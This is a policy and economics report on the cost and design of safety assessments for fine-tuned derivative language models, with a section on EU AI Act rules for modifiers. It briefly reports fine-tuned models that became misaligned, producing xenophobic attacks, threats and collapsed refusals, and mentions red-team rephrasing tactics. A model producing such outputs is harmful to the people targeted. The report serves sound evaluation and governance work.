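The assessor starts by writing down what the model is for, who will use it, what tools it can operate and whether anyone outside the organization will get the weights. The clinic's letter-sorter, for example, can only print one of three labels, while patients can ask anything of a chatbot that a startup has fine-tuned to answer questions about their health. If the startup also publishes the weights, it has to allow for uses it never planned.

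The next step is to list what could go wrong. For the letter-sorter, the main hazard is filing an urgent referral as a complaint. For the chatbot, the hazards include wrong doses, missed emergencies and bad answers to people considering suicide. Clinicians know these dangers better than engineers do, but they may not know about failures peculiar to fine-tuning, such as emergent misalignment, so the list needs input from both.

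An engineer then turns the list into prompts, runs them through the model and has another AI model grade the answers. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes a service that does most of this work. One GPT-4o model sends hostile prompts to the customer's application, and a second labels the risk in each answer from very low to high. The prompts should include harmless requests too, to catch excessive refusals. Someone also has to read a sample of the answers, since automatic graders make mistakes. The grader that Fraser and colleagues used had scored 81% on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human labels, corrected for chance.

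Human testers can find problems that a fixed list of prompts misses by rephrasing a refused request, spreading it over several messages or presenting it as fiction. For the chatbot, clinicians also need to judge whether a fluent answer is medically correct.

Most derivatives need no new tests of dangerous abilities, though one trained on virology or hacking might need them. One engineer can run an existing test, such as *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), which has 500 tasks in which a model looks for security flaws in software, but designing a new test for biological weapons takes biologists.

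To find out what fine-tuning changed, the assessor tests the base model with the same prompts, settings and grader as the fine-tuned one. The upstream developer's published scores are a fair comparison only if all three match. The assessor then writes up the results, and someone decides whether to release, restrict, retrain or drop the model. Microsoft's guidance on testing generative AI software also starts from a baseline and ends in a "go or no-go decision". It helps to set the pass marks before seeing the results, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad score.

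Published sources price whole tests, not steps, so the hours in the table are rough estimates for the chatbot.

| Step | One-off set-up | Each version assessed | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Engineer, 4 hours | None | None |
| Choose the hazards | Engineer, 8 hours; clinician, 8 hours | None | None |
| Run automated tests | Engineer, 24 hours | Engineer, 1 hour | About $20 per version |
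| Have people probe the model | Clinicians, 42 hours to write 250 questions | Clinicians, 30 hours; engineer, 16 hours | Negligible |
| Test dangerous abilities, if plausible | Specialists, possibly months | Engineer, a few hours | From under $1 to over $1,600 for one cyber test |
| Compare with the base model | Engineer, 4 hours | Engineer, 4 hours | One extra run, about $20 |
| Write up and decide | None | Engineer, 14 hours | None |

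### How many prompts are enough?

Any score from a limited set of prompts depends partly on luck. Suppose the base model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the derivative refuses 92%. The standard formula for the number of prompts that each model needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For 0.95 and 0.92, the formula gives about 1,050 prompts per model.

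With 200 prompts per model, the margin of error on the gap is nearly five points either way, and the test would detect the three-point drop less than a quarter of the time. Giving both models the same prompts helps if they tend to fail on the same ones, but even in the best case the test needs about 260 prompts. Large drops take far fewer prompts to detect, just over 70 for a fall from 95% to 80%. A small test can reveal a collapse in refusals like the one Qi and colleagues found after training on Alpaca, but it can't show that nothing has changed.

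The number of prompts needed also depends on the starting refusal rate. When that rate is near 50%, detecting a three-point gap takes about 4,300 prompts per model. Han and Takahashi had 4,239 prompts in their harmful-request tests but based their main scores on about 1,700 of them, or roughly 40%. The official Llama-3.2-1B model scored 55.8 on those tests, so a change of three points or less in one of its derivatives could easily be noise.

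The same model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Fraser and colleagues ran their 440-prompt test five times on individual models and found that scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model refused to write an attack on Asian students and told the user to be ashamed, but produced a xenophobic attack on another run. Taking several answers to each prompt averages out some of this variation, but asking 200 prompts five times still tests only 200 different requests.

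A model's settings can also affect the results. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average when the team raised the temperature, or randomness, from 0 to 0.7, but the change had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting that users can choose, which multiplies the number of runs.

Training also adds variation. Fraser and colleagues found with Llama and Dolly that the share of unsafe requests a model fulfils can be nine percentage points higher or lower depending on the random seed. If a startup retrains its model on the same data with the same settings, the new model may therefore behave differently, and the old results are only a rough guide to it.

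Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are especially inconsistent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a test in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If refusals are similarly inconsistent, one refusal is weak evidence that an agent will refuse the next time.

### Three levels of assessment and their prices

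An automated check of a small chat model is cheap. Suppose an engineer collects five answers to each of 1,050 prompts, or 5,250 answers. Generating them with an 8-billion-parameter model should take no more than an hour on a rented H100 chip, which costs $5.49 at Together AI's rate. If each answer and its grading instructions total 1,000 tokens, and the grading model costs $3 per million tokens, grading adds about $16. The total compute cost is about $21, well below the cost of an hour of the engineer's time.

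Published figures for small models are in the same range or lower. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, a 3-billion-parameter model finished all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on one H100, for $0.82. The same test would have cost over $600 at the prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, or $1,658 with an agent that can launch helpers. The paper left Anthropic's models out because the runs were too expensive.

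Safety tests of agents mostly cost tens or hundreds of dollars. *ORBIT* (2026) gives $40.76 for 50 runs of a coding task with GPT-5.4 under the watch of a smaller monitoring model. *Risky-Bench* (2026) ran about 1,000 tasks per model and estimated the cost at $50 to $500, depending on the model. (Its own prices and token counts imply about $1,050 for the most expensive one.)

General tests of agents' abilities can cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that running one software-engineering benchmark once cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of another such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had stayed roughly constant on average but reached thousands of dollars for some models.

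Shorter tests can save money. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers have cut the compute for one large set of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. But a test that is long enough to rank models may be too short to rule out a small rise in harmful answers, and it may leave out the few prompts that cover a rare hazard.

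A domain-specific assessment, such as one for medical advice, costs much more because experts have to read the answers. There seems to be no published price for one from 2025 or 2026. At assumed rates of $150 an hour for clinicians and $100 for engineers, the hours in the table cost about $8,000 for each version of the chatbot, including the automated check. The one-off set-up adds $11,500. Two clinicians would each read 250 answers, at three minutes per answer, and spend the remaining five hours probing the model. With 250 questions, they could reliably detect a fall in acceptable answers from 95% to 88%, but not a smaller one.

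Ready-made question sets could reduce the set-up cost. For example, Fraser and colleagues list MedSafetyBench, a collection of harmful medical requests. It tests whether a model refuses those requests, but not whether it gives correct answers to the ordinary questions patients ask.

Frontier-style testing for biological or cyber ability is a research programme. The EU's AI Office offered contracts worth €9.08 million in total for help assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models. The work includes risk-modelling workshops and developing evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and €2 million for cyber offence. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the CBRN contract and will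 supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*).

Those sums pay for building tests as well as running them, and they cover more than one model, so they don't give a price per assessment. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions a year, which isn't a price per assessment either. There seems to be no public figure for a full biological or cyber assessment of one derivative, and the unit prices for cyber benchmarks cover only compute, so any firm cost quoted for this level, high or low, is a guess.

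### Automatic checks in fine-tuning services

OpenAI and Microsoft routinely run automated safety assessments on fine-tuned versions of their closed models. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts and sexual content involving minors. Each category has a fixed pass mark. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. In a log that Fraser and colleagues published in June 2025, training took about 42 minutes and the safety check took another 13.

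Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Microsoft first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same four kinds of content. The service records only whether the customer may deploy the model. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft doesn't charge them for the training run if their model fails.

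These checks should catch a model that has plainly become hateful or violent, and Microsoft's first check can stop bad data before it does damage. How much they miss is unclear, because neither company's documentation gives the pass marks or an error rate. At least one flawed model, the version of GPT-4o-mini that produced threats and crude insults after training on Dolly, must have passed OpenAI's check, because OpenAI had enabled it for use.

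The checks can also block harmless models. A customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that a model for planning data analysis had failed even though the same data and settings had passed before. According to a reply, OpenAI had released a fix. Users in another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, complained that the company had rejected clean training files without a clear explanation. A startup with a release date has to allow for false alarms, though a few complaints can't establish how common they are.

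A model can pass and still be unsuited to its purpose. None of Microsoft's four categories covers a wrong dose or a missed emergency, for example, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations for their use case. Running evaluations can also cause problems. While Fraser and colleagues were testing their models, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the benchmark. They finished the study without those questions.

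OpenAI's check still exists in early December 2026, but few customers can use it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* confirms that the company tests all fine-tuned models, but its *Deprecations* shows that it has been closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. After 6 January 2027 there will be no new self-serve models to check. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could run their own tests, to close on 30 November 2026, and has pointed them to another tool, Promptfoo.

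Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt*, published in February 2026, still promoted fine-tuning on the company's Foundry service. Microsoft's description of the safety check names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so it is unclear whether newer models get the same check.

### Safety cards

An assessment helps other people only if they can find out what the assessor tested. On model hubs, the usual place for this is the model card, a page about the model written by its developer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. It found that 498 had a card and 376 had what the team counted as safety-specific fields. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

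Even this may overstate how much the cards cover. The team's keyword search matched 256 cards to the category for CBRN weapons. But that category's keywords include any word that starts with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count.

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for reporting which models a derivative descends from, which other models' outputs helped train it and how it got its safety training. The card also covers how the model behaved in tests, with the number of prompts, the grader and the date. The proposal includes example checklists for medical content, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety. Each card applies to one release only, and anyone who fine-tunes the model "must update or replace" the card with new evaluations.

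The template is less clear about how thorough those evaluations must be. It recommends at least a spot check of key safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, and calls for rerunning the behaviour tests after "significant modifications", which it does not define. Benchmark scores are optional. A renewed card could be based on a careful assessment or on a handful of prompts. If a model refuses all of 20 harmful prompts, its true refusal rate could still be as low as 86%. Readers could see that the test set was small if the modifier filled in the field for its size.

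A card is useful for recording facts that the modifier knows and others would struggle to reconstruct, such as the base model and the source of the training data. It is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the modifier writes it and has a reason to present the model well. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform. These would make the cards more trustworthy, but someone would have to pay for them.

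The paper also argues that disclosure is unlikely to be unduly burdensome because the readers of these cards are technically capable. Their skill is a reason to expect the cards to be useful, but it is little evidence of how much work a card takes to write. The paper does not estimate how long the template takes to complete. A startup that has already run the tests could probably fill it in quickly, while a volunteer who hasn't would need to run them first or leave much of it blank.

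### A year's budget for a startup

Suppose the startup with the health chatbot trains 40 versions in a year and releases six. At Together AI's minimum charge of $4 per job, training all 40 costs $160. The table compares the cost of assessing all 40 versions with the cost of assessing only the six releases. It uses $120 per automated check (one engineer's hour and the compute) and $8,000 per medical assessment, plus the one-off set-up costs of $4,000 and $11,500 respectively.

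| Assessment | Every version (40) | Every release (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | $8,800 | $4,720 |
| Medical assessment, including the automated check | $331,500 | $59,500 |
| Agent safety test at *Risky-Bench*'s estimates, compute only | $2,000 to $20,000 | $300 to $3,000 |
| Frontier-style biological test | No published price | No published price |

With automated checks, covering every version costs about $4,000 more than covering the releases, which is modest for a company that pays engineers. The extra checks can pay for themselves if they reveal a bad training run early. But with 40 comparisons at the 5% significance level, an average of two would show a change even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, and someone would have to investigate each one.

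Medical assessments of all 40 versions would cost $272,000 more than assessments of only the six releases, and patients never use the other 34 versions. Assessing every version would also take about 2,600 hours of staff time, more than one person works in a year, compared with about 390 for the releases. The startup trains a new version every nine days on average, so a two-week assessment of each one would hold up development. Running the automated check on all 40 versions and the medical assessment only on the six releases would cost about $64,000.

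These totals depend on the assumed hours and pay. If clinicians needed half the time for each assessment, assessing every version would still cost about $240,000. Cheaper computing would hardly reduce that cost, because compute makes up only about $20 of each $8,000 assessment.

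## Who makes derivatives, and how would the cost fall on them?

The startup with the health chatbot can at least use its sales revenue to help pay for an assessment. Many people who publish derivatives earn nothing from them, and upload a model to Hugging Face because they find it useful or enjoy making it. theCUBE Research reports that the number of public models there grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. A duty to assess every derivative would cover many models that almost nobody uses.

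### How many derivatives are there?

Nobody has an exact count of derivatives, because Hugging Face lists a model's parent only if the maker records it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed data on 1.86 million models on the site. It found about 320,000 recorded links between a parent model and its derivative for which licences could be compared, or roughly one for every six models. The true share of derivatives is probably higher, since some makers don't record the parent.

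The number of derivatives also depends on how "derivative" is defined. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Counting every model with a Qwen tag raised the figure to over 200,000. By August, Hugging Face's count was 151,448, according to a passage from its later report quoted by Constellation Research. That same month, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gave Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. A law that left "derivative" undefined could therefore cover twice as many models as its drafters expected.

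Qwen is the most popular starting point on any of these counts. The August report lists 82,506 derivatives for Google, and its comparison with Qwen implies about 58,000 for Meta. China's lead is larger among new derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the descendants of about 1,500 language models, excluding derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on personal computers. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, with Qwen alone at 69%. The share built on European models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%. A startup that wants to reuse the base model's test results will therefore often need to get them from a company in China.

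Most fine-tunes are one step from their base model. Of the 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent in Laufer and colleagues' data, 40,922 (21%) were made from another fine-tune, and 10,965 were at least three steps from the original model. Some model families span nearly 40 generations. When a volunteer fine-tunes someone else's fine-tune, the original developer's tests predate both sets of changes, and whoever made the first fine-tune may never have tested it.

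Very few of these models have many users. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads. theCUBE's newer percentages imply only about 426,000 such models, even though the site has grown. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two sources almost certainly count differently.

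Hugging Face's March report also says that the top 200 models make up 49.6% of downloads, which looks like a mistake. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, the combined set of the 200 most downloaded in each of 265 weeks. Even so, about 0.15% of the models received about half of all downloads.

Download counts are a rough guide to use. Lambert and Brand note that automated software can download a small model repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and run it for all its customers. None of these statistics include the clinic's letter-sorter, because it never leaves the clinic's computer.

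### Documentation and licences

Anyone who assesses a derivative needs to know what it came from and what its maker did to it. Almost all the most popular models have a model card, but Laufer and colleagues found one for only 67% of models on the whole site. Cards were missing far more often for models with no recorded relatives, whose ancestry is therefore also unknown.

Recorded derivatives nearly always had a card, but it was about half as long as the parent's on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the training software wrote at least part of the text. Such a card may list the learning rate and the final loss, but it is unlikely to explain where the training examples came from or what the model should not be used for.

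Licences also often change between a model and its derivative. In Laufer and colleagues' data, this happened in 15% of cases, or about 48,000, and the new terms were mostly looser. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it prohibits certain uses. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those conditions. Some of these changes may breach the original terms, though a maker who picks a familiar licence from a menu may not realise it. Longpre and colleagues found that 31% of downloads in 2025 were of models with no documented licence.

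Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. If many makers don't copy the right licence, which is free and takes a minute, far fewer would pay for a safety assessment unless somebody checked.

### Who would sign, and who would pay?

Longpre and colleagues found that companies' models fell from 69% of Hugging Face downloads in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' models rose from 17% to 39%. In 2025, online communities accounted for 10%, universities 9% and non-profits 5%. These figures include original models as well as derivatives, and image and sound models as well as text models. Some of the individuals will be employees or founders using a personal account.

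A hobbyist would have to pay for the assessment and sign it personally, perhaps under a screen name. If a $4 training job required an assessment costing several hundred dollars, many hobbyists would stop publishing or would upload their models to a site that doesn't check for one. A regulator would also struggle to find them. Among models less than a year old, 58% of downloads went to those made by unaffiliated individuals or by online groups with no home country. Exempting hobbyists would solve the problem of cost, but an exemption for every individual account would cover more than a third of all downloads.

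In a university, the professor who runs the project would probably sign, since the student who trained the model may leave within a year. The money for the assessment would have to come from the research grant, and a grant awarded before the rule existed won't have a budget line for it. If nobody signs, the researchers can still publish the paper but not the weights, and without the weights other researchers can't check the work properly. Safety researchers also sometimes make misaligned models on purpose to study them, as Betley and colleagues did. They could still share such models under a rule that only requires them to report the results, but not under one that requires the model to pass.

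At a startup that sells a specialised model, a founder or the head of engineering would sign the assessment. The company pays at first, and then its investors or customers do. Without a signature, a hospital may refuse to buy the model, or may buy it anyway and take on a risk it can't judge. Startups are the group most likely to find an assessment both affordable and painful. A company with some funding could afford the health chatbot's budget of about $64,000 a year, but the same money could pay part of an engineer's salary.

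Large firms already employ people who sign documents such as safety assessments. More than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but most of what a bank or an insurer fine-tunes is probably for its own use. If nobody at the firm signs an assessment, the model may go into use without anyone outside the firm knowing it exists. A duty that depends on publication would therefore apply to a volunteer who shares a model, but not to a bank that uses an unpublished one to screen customers.

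Organisations such as lmstudio-community and mlx-community, which quantise other people's models or convert them to other formats, don't fit into these categories. Together with a third, comfy, these two accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Such organisations may publish several versions of one model at different sizes. If each version counted as a new derivative, these volunteers would face more assessments than almost anyone else, mostly for changes meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

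### Why a fixed cost weighs more on small makers

Williams and colleagues note that regulation can have a disproportionate impact on small actors. They don't measure the effect, but the arithmetic is simple. An assessment has a set-up cost F, for choosing the tests and getting them to run, and a cost c for each model tested. If a maker assesses n models, the average cost per model is

F/n + c.

For the automated check in the startup's budget, F was $4,000 and c was $120. A hobbyist who publishes one model would pay $4,120, the startup would pay $787 for each of its six releases, and a company that assesses 1,000 models would pay $124 per model. The hobbyist would pay about 33 times as much per model as the large company for the same test.

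The cost also falls more heavily on products with few customers. An $8,000 medical assessment adds 80 cents per customer for a product with 10,000 customers and $80 for one with 100. A fine-tune for a rare disease or a language with few speakers may have only 100 potential customers, but detecting the same drop in quality takes as many test questions as it would for a popular product.

Assessments can also hurt developers by delaying release. Hugging Face reports that developers' engagement with a new open model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, so people who want to build on the model have an incentive to publish quickly. A two-week assessment would use up a third of that period. A large company can have one team assess a model while another prepares the next, but a founder who does both jobs has to stop training to assess a model.

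Shared tools could remove much of this disadvantage. If a university or a government published a free test that ran with one command, F would fall close to zero for everyone, and the hobbyist would pay little more per model than the large company. Such a test would work for refusals and other general behaviour, but it wouldn't help much with medical advice, because clinicians would still have to read the answers.

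### How far the total depends on scope

The total cost to makers is the number of derivatives published in a year, times the share that the rule covers, times the cost of each assessment. According to the August report, Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, which comes to about 71,000 a year. If Qwen has 69% of new derivatives, as in Lambert and Brand's February data, makers publish about 100,000 a year in total, though this figure is rough because the two sources count differently. A separate estimate is higher, at about 150,000 a year, based on the roughly 900,000 models added to the site annually and the assumption that one in six is a derivative.

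The table uses 100,000. The low unit cost is the $120 automated check, and the high one is the $8,000 medical assessment.

| Derivatives covered | Number a year | At $120 each | At $8,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | $12 million | $800 million |
| Those that reach 200 downloads (14.4%) | 14,400 | $1.7 million | $115 million |
| The most downloaded 1.5% | 1,500 | $180,000 | $12 million |

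The largest total is more than 4,000 times the smallest. A cheap check of every derivative costs the same as a thorough assessment of the top 1.5%, which account for nearly all downloads. Any single figure for the cost of assessing derivatives depends on the scope chosen, and that choice affects the total more than any error in the hourly rates.

The table leaves out set-up costs. If each of the 100,000 derivatives had a different maker, and each maker spent $4,000 preparing the automated check, the top left cell would rise from $12 million to $412 million. The real number of makers is smaller, but nobody seems to have counted them. Using download shares for the whole site is also a simplification, since derivatives may be less popular than original models. The $800 million figure is an upper bound for an unreasonably broad rule, not a forecast, because few derivatives give medical advice.

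Downloads are also an imperfect measure of danger. A model built to write fraudulent letters could do harm with only ten downloads. A maker also can't know before release whether a model will be among the 1.5%, so a rule based on popularity can apply only after people have started using the model.

### Does regulation deter startups?

No government has imposed a safety assessment on every derivative, so nobody has measured what such a rule would do to startups. The closest rule whose effects have been measured is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It requires firms of every size to justify and document their use of personal data.

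*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. An app store resembles a model hub in that anyone can publish cheaply, most products have few users, and nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. If half of new apps never appear, some of the missing ones would have become popular. The study also estimates that users lost about a third of the value they got from apps, but that figure comes from an economic model and is less certain than the counts of apps.

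Investment fell too. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology firms in the EU with those in the United States. In the short run after the law took effect, the EU firms got fewer deals and less money per deal relative to the American ones.

Small suppliers can also lose business when their customers worry about compliance. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 the overall change had faded, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators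 were watching most closely.

These studies make it hard to dismiss the claim that broad rules deter small firms, but they don't estimate the effect on derivatives. The GDPR limits what firms can do with personal data, which restricts how some of them earn money, and violations can bring large fines. A safety assessment would add a cost but would ban the product only if the model failed. A $120 check would probably have a much smaller effect than the GDPR, while a compulsory $8,000 assessment for every free model could easily reduce publication by more than half.

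Figures for the EU AI Act are mostly forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that for an average high-risk AI system costing €170,000 to develop, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, that is 5% to 9% of the development cost. The same sum would be thousands of times the price of the $4 training job, though the estimate was for high-risk systems, not for fine-tunes as such.

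Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, and used a cost study by the research institute CEPS. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), who worked at CEPS, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that Mueller had applied a worst case far too widely, since many firms already do some of what the law requires. The two groups disagreed about the cost because they made different assumptions about which systems the law covers and what firms already do.

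In 2022, the appliedAI Initiative, a German industry network, surveyed 113 European AI startups about the draft EU AI Act. Half expected it to slow down AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. Founders know their own finances, but they were judging an unfinished law and had a reason to sound worried. Data on how many startups later left would be better evidence.

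Lobbying is even weaker evidence. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed an open letter on open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips for training and running such models, and Microsoft rents out the computing power. According to Rai, Nvidia had also recently released new open-weight models of its own. The letter is good evidence of what these companies want from lawmakers, and they may be right, but it doesn't measure how many five-person startups would close. An open letter from safety campaigners likewise wouldn't measure how many people derivatives have harmed.

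The value of the derivatives a rule might prevent is equally uncertain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models are limited. They rely instead on research about open science and open-source software, which suggests large benefits. Those benefits come from a whole body of shared work, though, so losing the least-used 85% of derivatives might reduce them very little. It might also remove a model that would later have become popular.

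### Who pays when nobody assesses

Supporters of assessments reply that someone pays for testing whether or not a law requires it. Suppose 50 clinics are thinking of buying the startup's health chatbot. If the startup pays $8,000 to assess a release and shares the results, every clinic can use them. If each clinic instead pays for the same tests itself, the total is $400,000. The saving would be less than the $392,000 difference, because clinics would still want to try the chatbot with their own patients and software, but they would not all need to check the same 250 medical answers.

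Many buyers would do no tests. Han and Takahashi describe organisations that load published derivatives without knowing how the makers trained them and without the budget to repeat the safety training. They have to decide whether to release, withhold or patch a model they know little about. If they guess wrong, the harm falls on their own users, and may also fall on people with no connection to the product, such as someone who receives a fraudulent letter. The maker and the buyer will not take these people into account when they agree on a price.

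Careful competitors lose out as well. The startup that spends $64,000 a year on assessments has to recover $12.80 from each customer if it has 5,000 of them. A rival that tests nothing can charge less. If customers can't tell the two products apart, they will buy the cheaper one, and the careful startup has a reason to stop testing. Economists call this the market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. A duty that applies to both companies removes the rival's advantage if someone enforces it. Otherwise, only the honest company pays for assessments, and its position gets worse.

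An assessment can also help win customers, particularly hospitals, banks and governments, which often ask suppliers for evidence before they buy. Research on the GDPR offers some support for this. *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation* (Martin, Matt et al., 2019) found that the law both stimulated and constrained innovation among startups. Some firms dropped products because of it, while others found a market in helping people comply.

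There is little evidence that safety information attracts users to AI models. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those journals give papers, had 29 times as many downloads as those without. They suggest that a DOI may make a model look more trustworthy, but also that people may choose models that are already popular and well documented. If safety information attracted many users, the most popular models would probably be the best documented, but the audit by Chae and colleagues found no such pattern.

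The commercial argument also applies only to models that someone sells. A volunteer who gives a model away earns no more from a good assessment than from a bad one. The model's users benefit from the assessment, but they are scattered and pay nothing, so a rule that makes the volunteer pay puts the whole cost on the person with the least to gain.

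## When does EU law treat a fine-tuned model as a new one?

Most people who fine-tune a model take on no new duties under the EU AI Act, which does not require a safety assessment of every derivative. But someone who modifies a model can become a "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops a model or an AI system and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers carry most of the Act's duties, wherever they are based.

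Someone who fine-tunes a model can become a provider under EU law in two ways. They become the provider of a new model if they change a general-purpose AI model enough. They become the provider of a high-risk AI system if they build software for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, however small the fine-tune. (A system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window.) A $4 training job is far too small to create a new model in this sense, but it can still be part of a hiring tool.

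### The one-third rule

The Act's preamble mentions that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, addressed this in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that could come from the abilities of the most advanced models.

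Because modifiers may find it hard to judge what is significant, the Commission added an indicative sign that they can calculate:

training compute of the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model.

By the usual formula for compute, someone who updates every weight reaches the one-third threshold after training on a third as many tokens as the original developer used, whatever the size of the model. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute with a large model than with a small one, so a fixed number would not treat them equally.

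Pre-training the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. To reach the threshold, the modifier would need 500,000 times as much data, or about 5 trillion tokens, which would cost between $1.7 million and $1.9 million at Together AI's rates. Baseten's largest dataset, at 180 million tokens, is too small by a factor of nearly 28,000.

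Some upstream developers don't reveal how much compute they used. If a modifier can't be expected to know the amount and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Neither, and the original has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) |
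| Neither, and the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) |

If Meta had published nothing about the training of its 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold would be about seven times lower. A developer that withholds training details can therefore make the rule stricter for everyone who modifies its model. This makes little difference to small modifiers, since the example fine-tune would still be about 70,000 times below the threshold.

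### Who might cross the line?

The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might yet meet the criterion, but it expected that more could as modifiers used more compute. It gave no example of one that had. The most likely candidates are companies that train an open-weight model with a very long run of reinforcement learning. A modification reaches the threshold when it makes up a quarter of the finished model's total compute. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning was as high as 32%, so a company that used that share to modify someone else's model would exceed the threshold. If a company's own training made up more than half of the total, it would use more than three times the threshold amount.

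It is less clear how much of the compute in a reinforcement learning run counts. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, which could leave out the compute used to generate the model's attempts. For a model with systemic risk, it also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer later discards. Two companies could therefore do the same run, one on a base model with systemic risk and the other on one without, and have to report very different totals.

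Quantisation involves little or no training, so groups such as lmstudio-community, which convert other people's models, should stay well below the threshold. Distillation produces a separate model, and the test is whether that model is itself general-purpose. The Commission's indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose even if its training used more compute than that.

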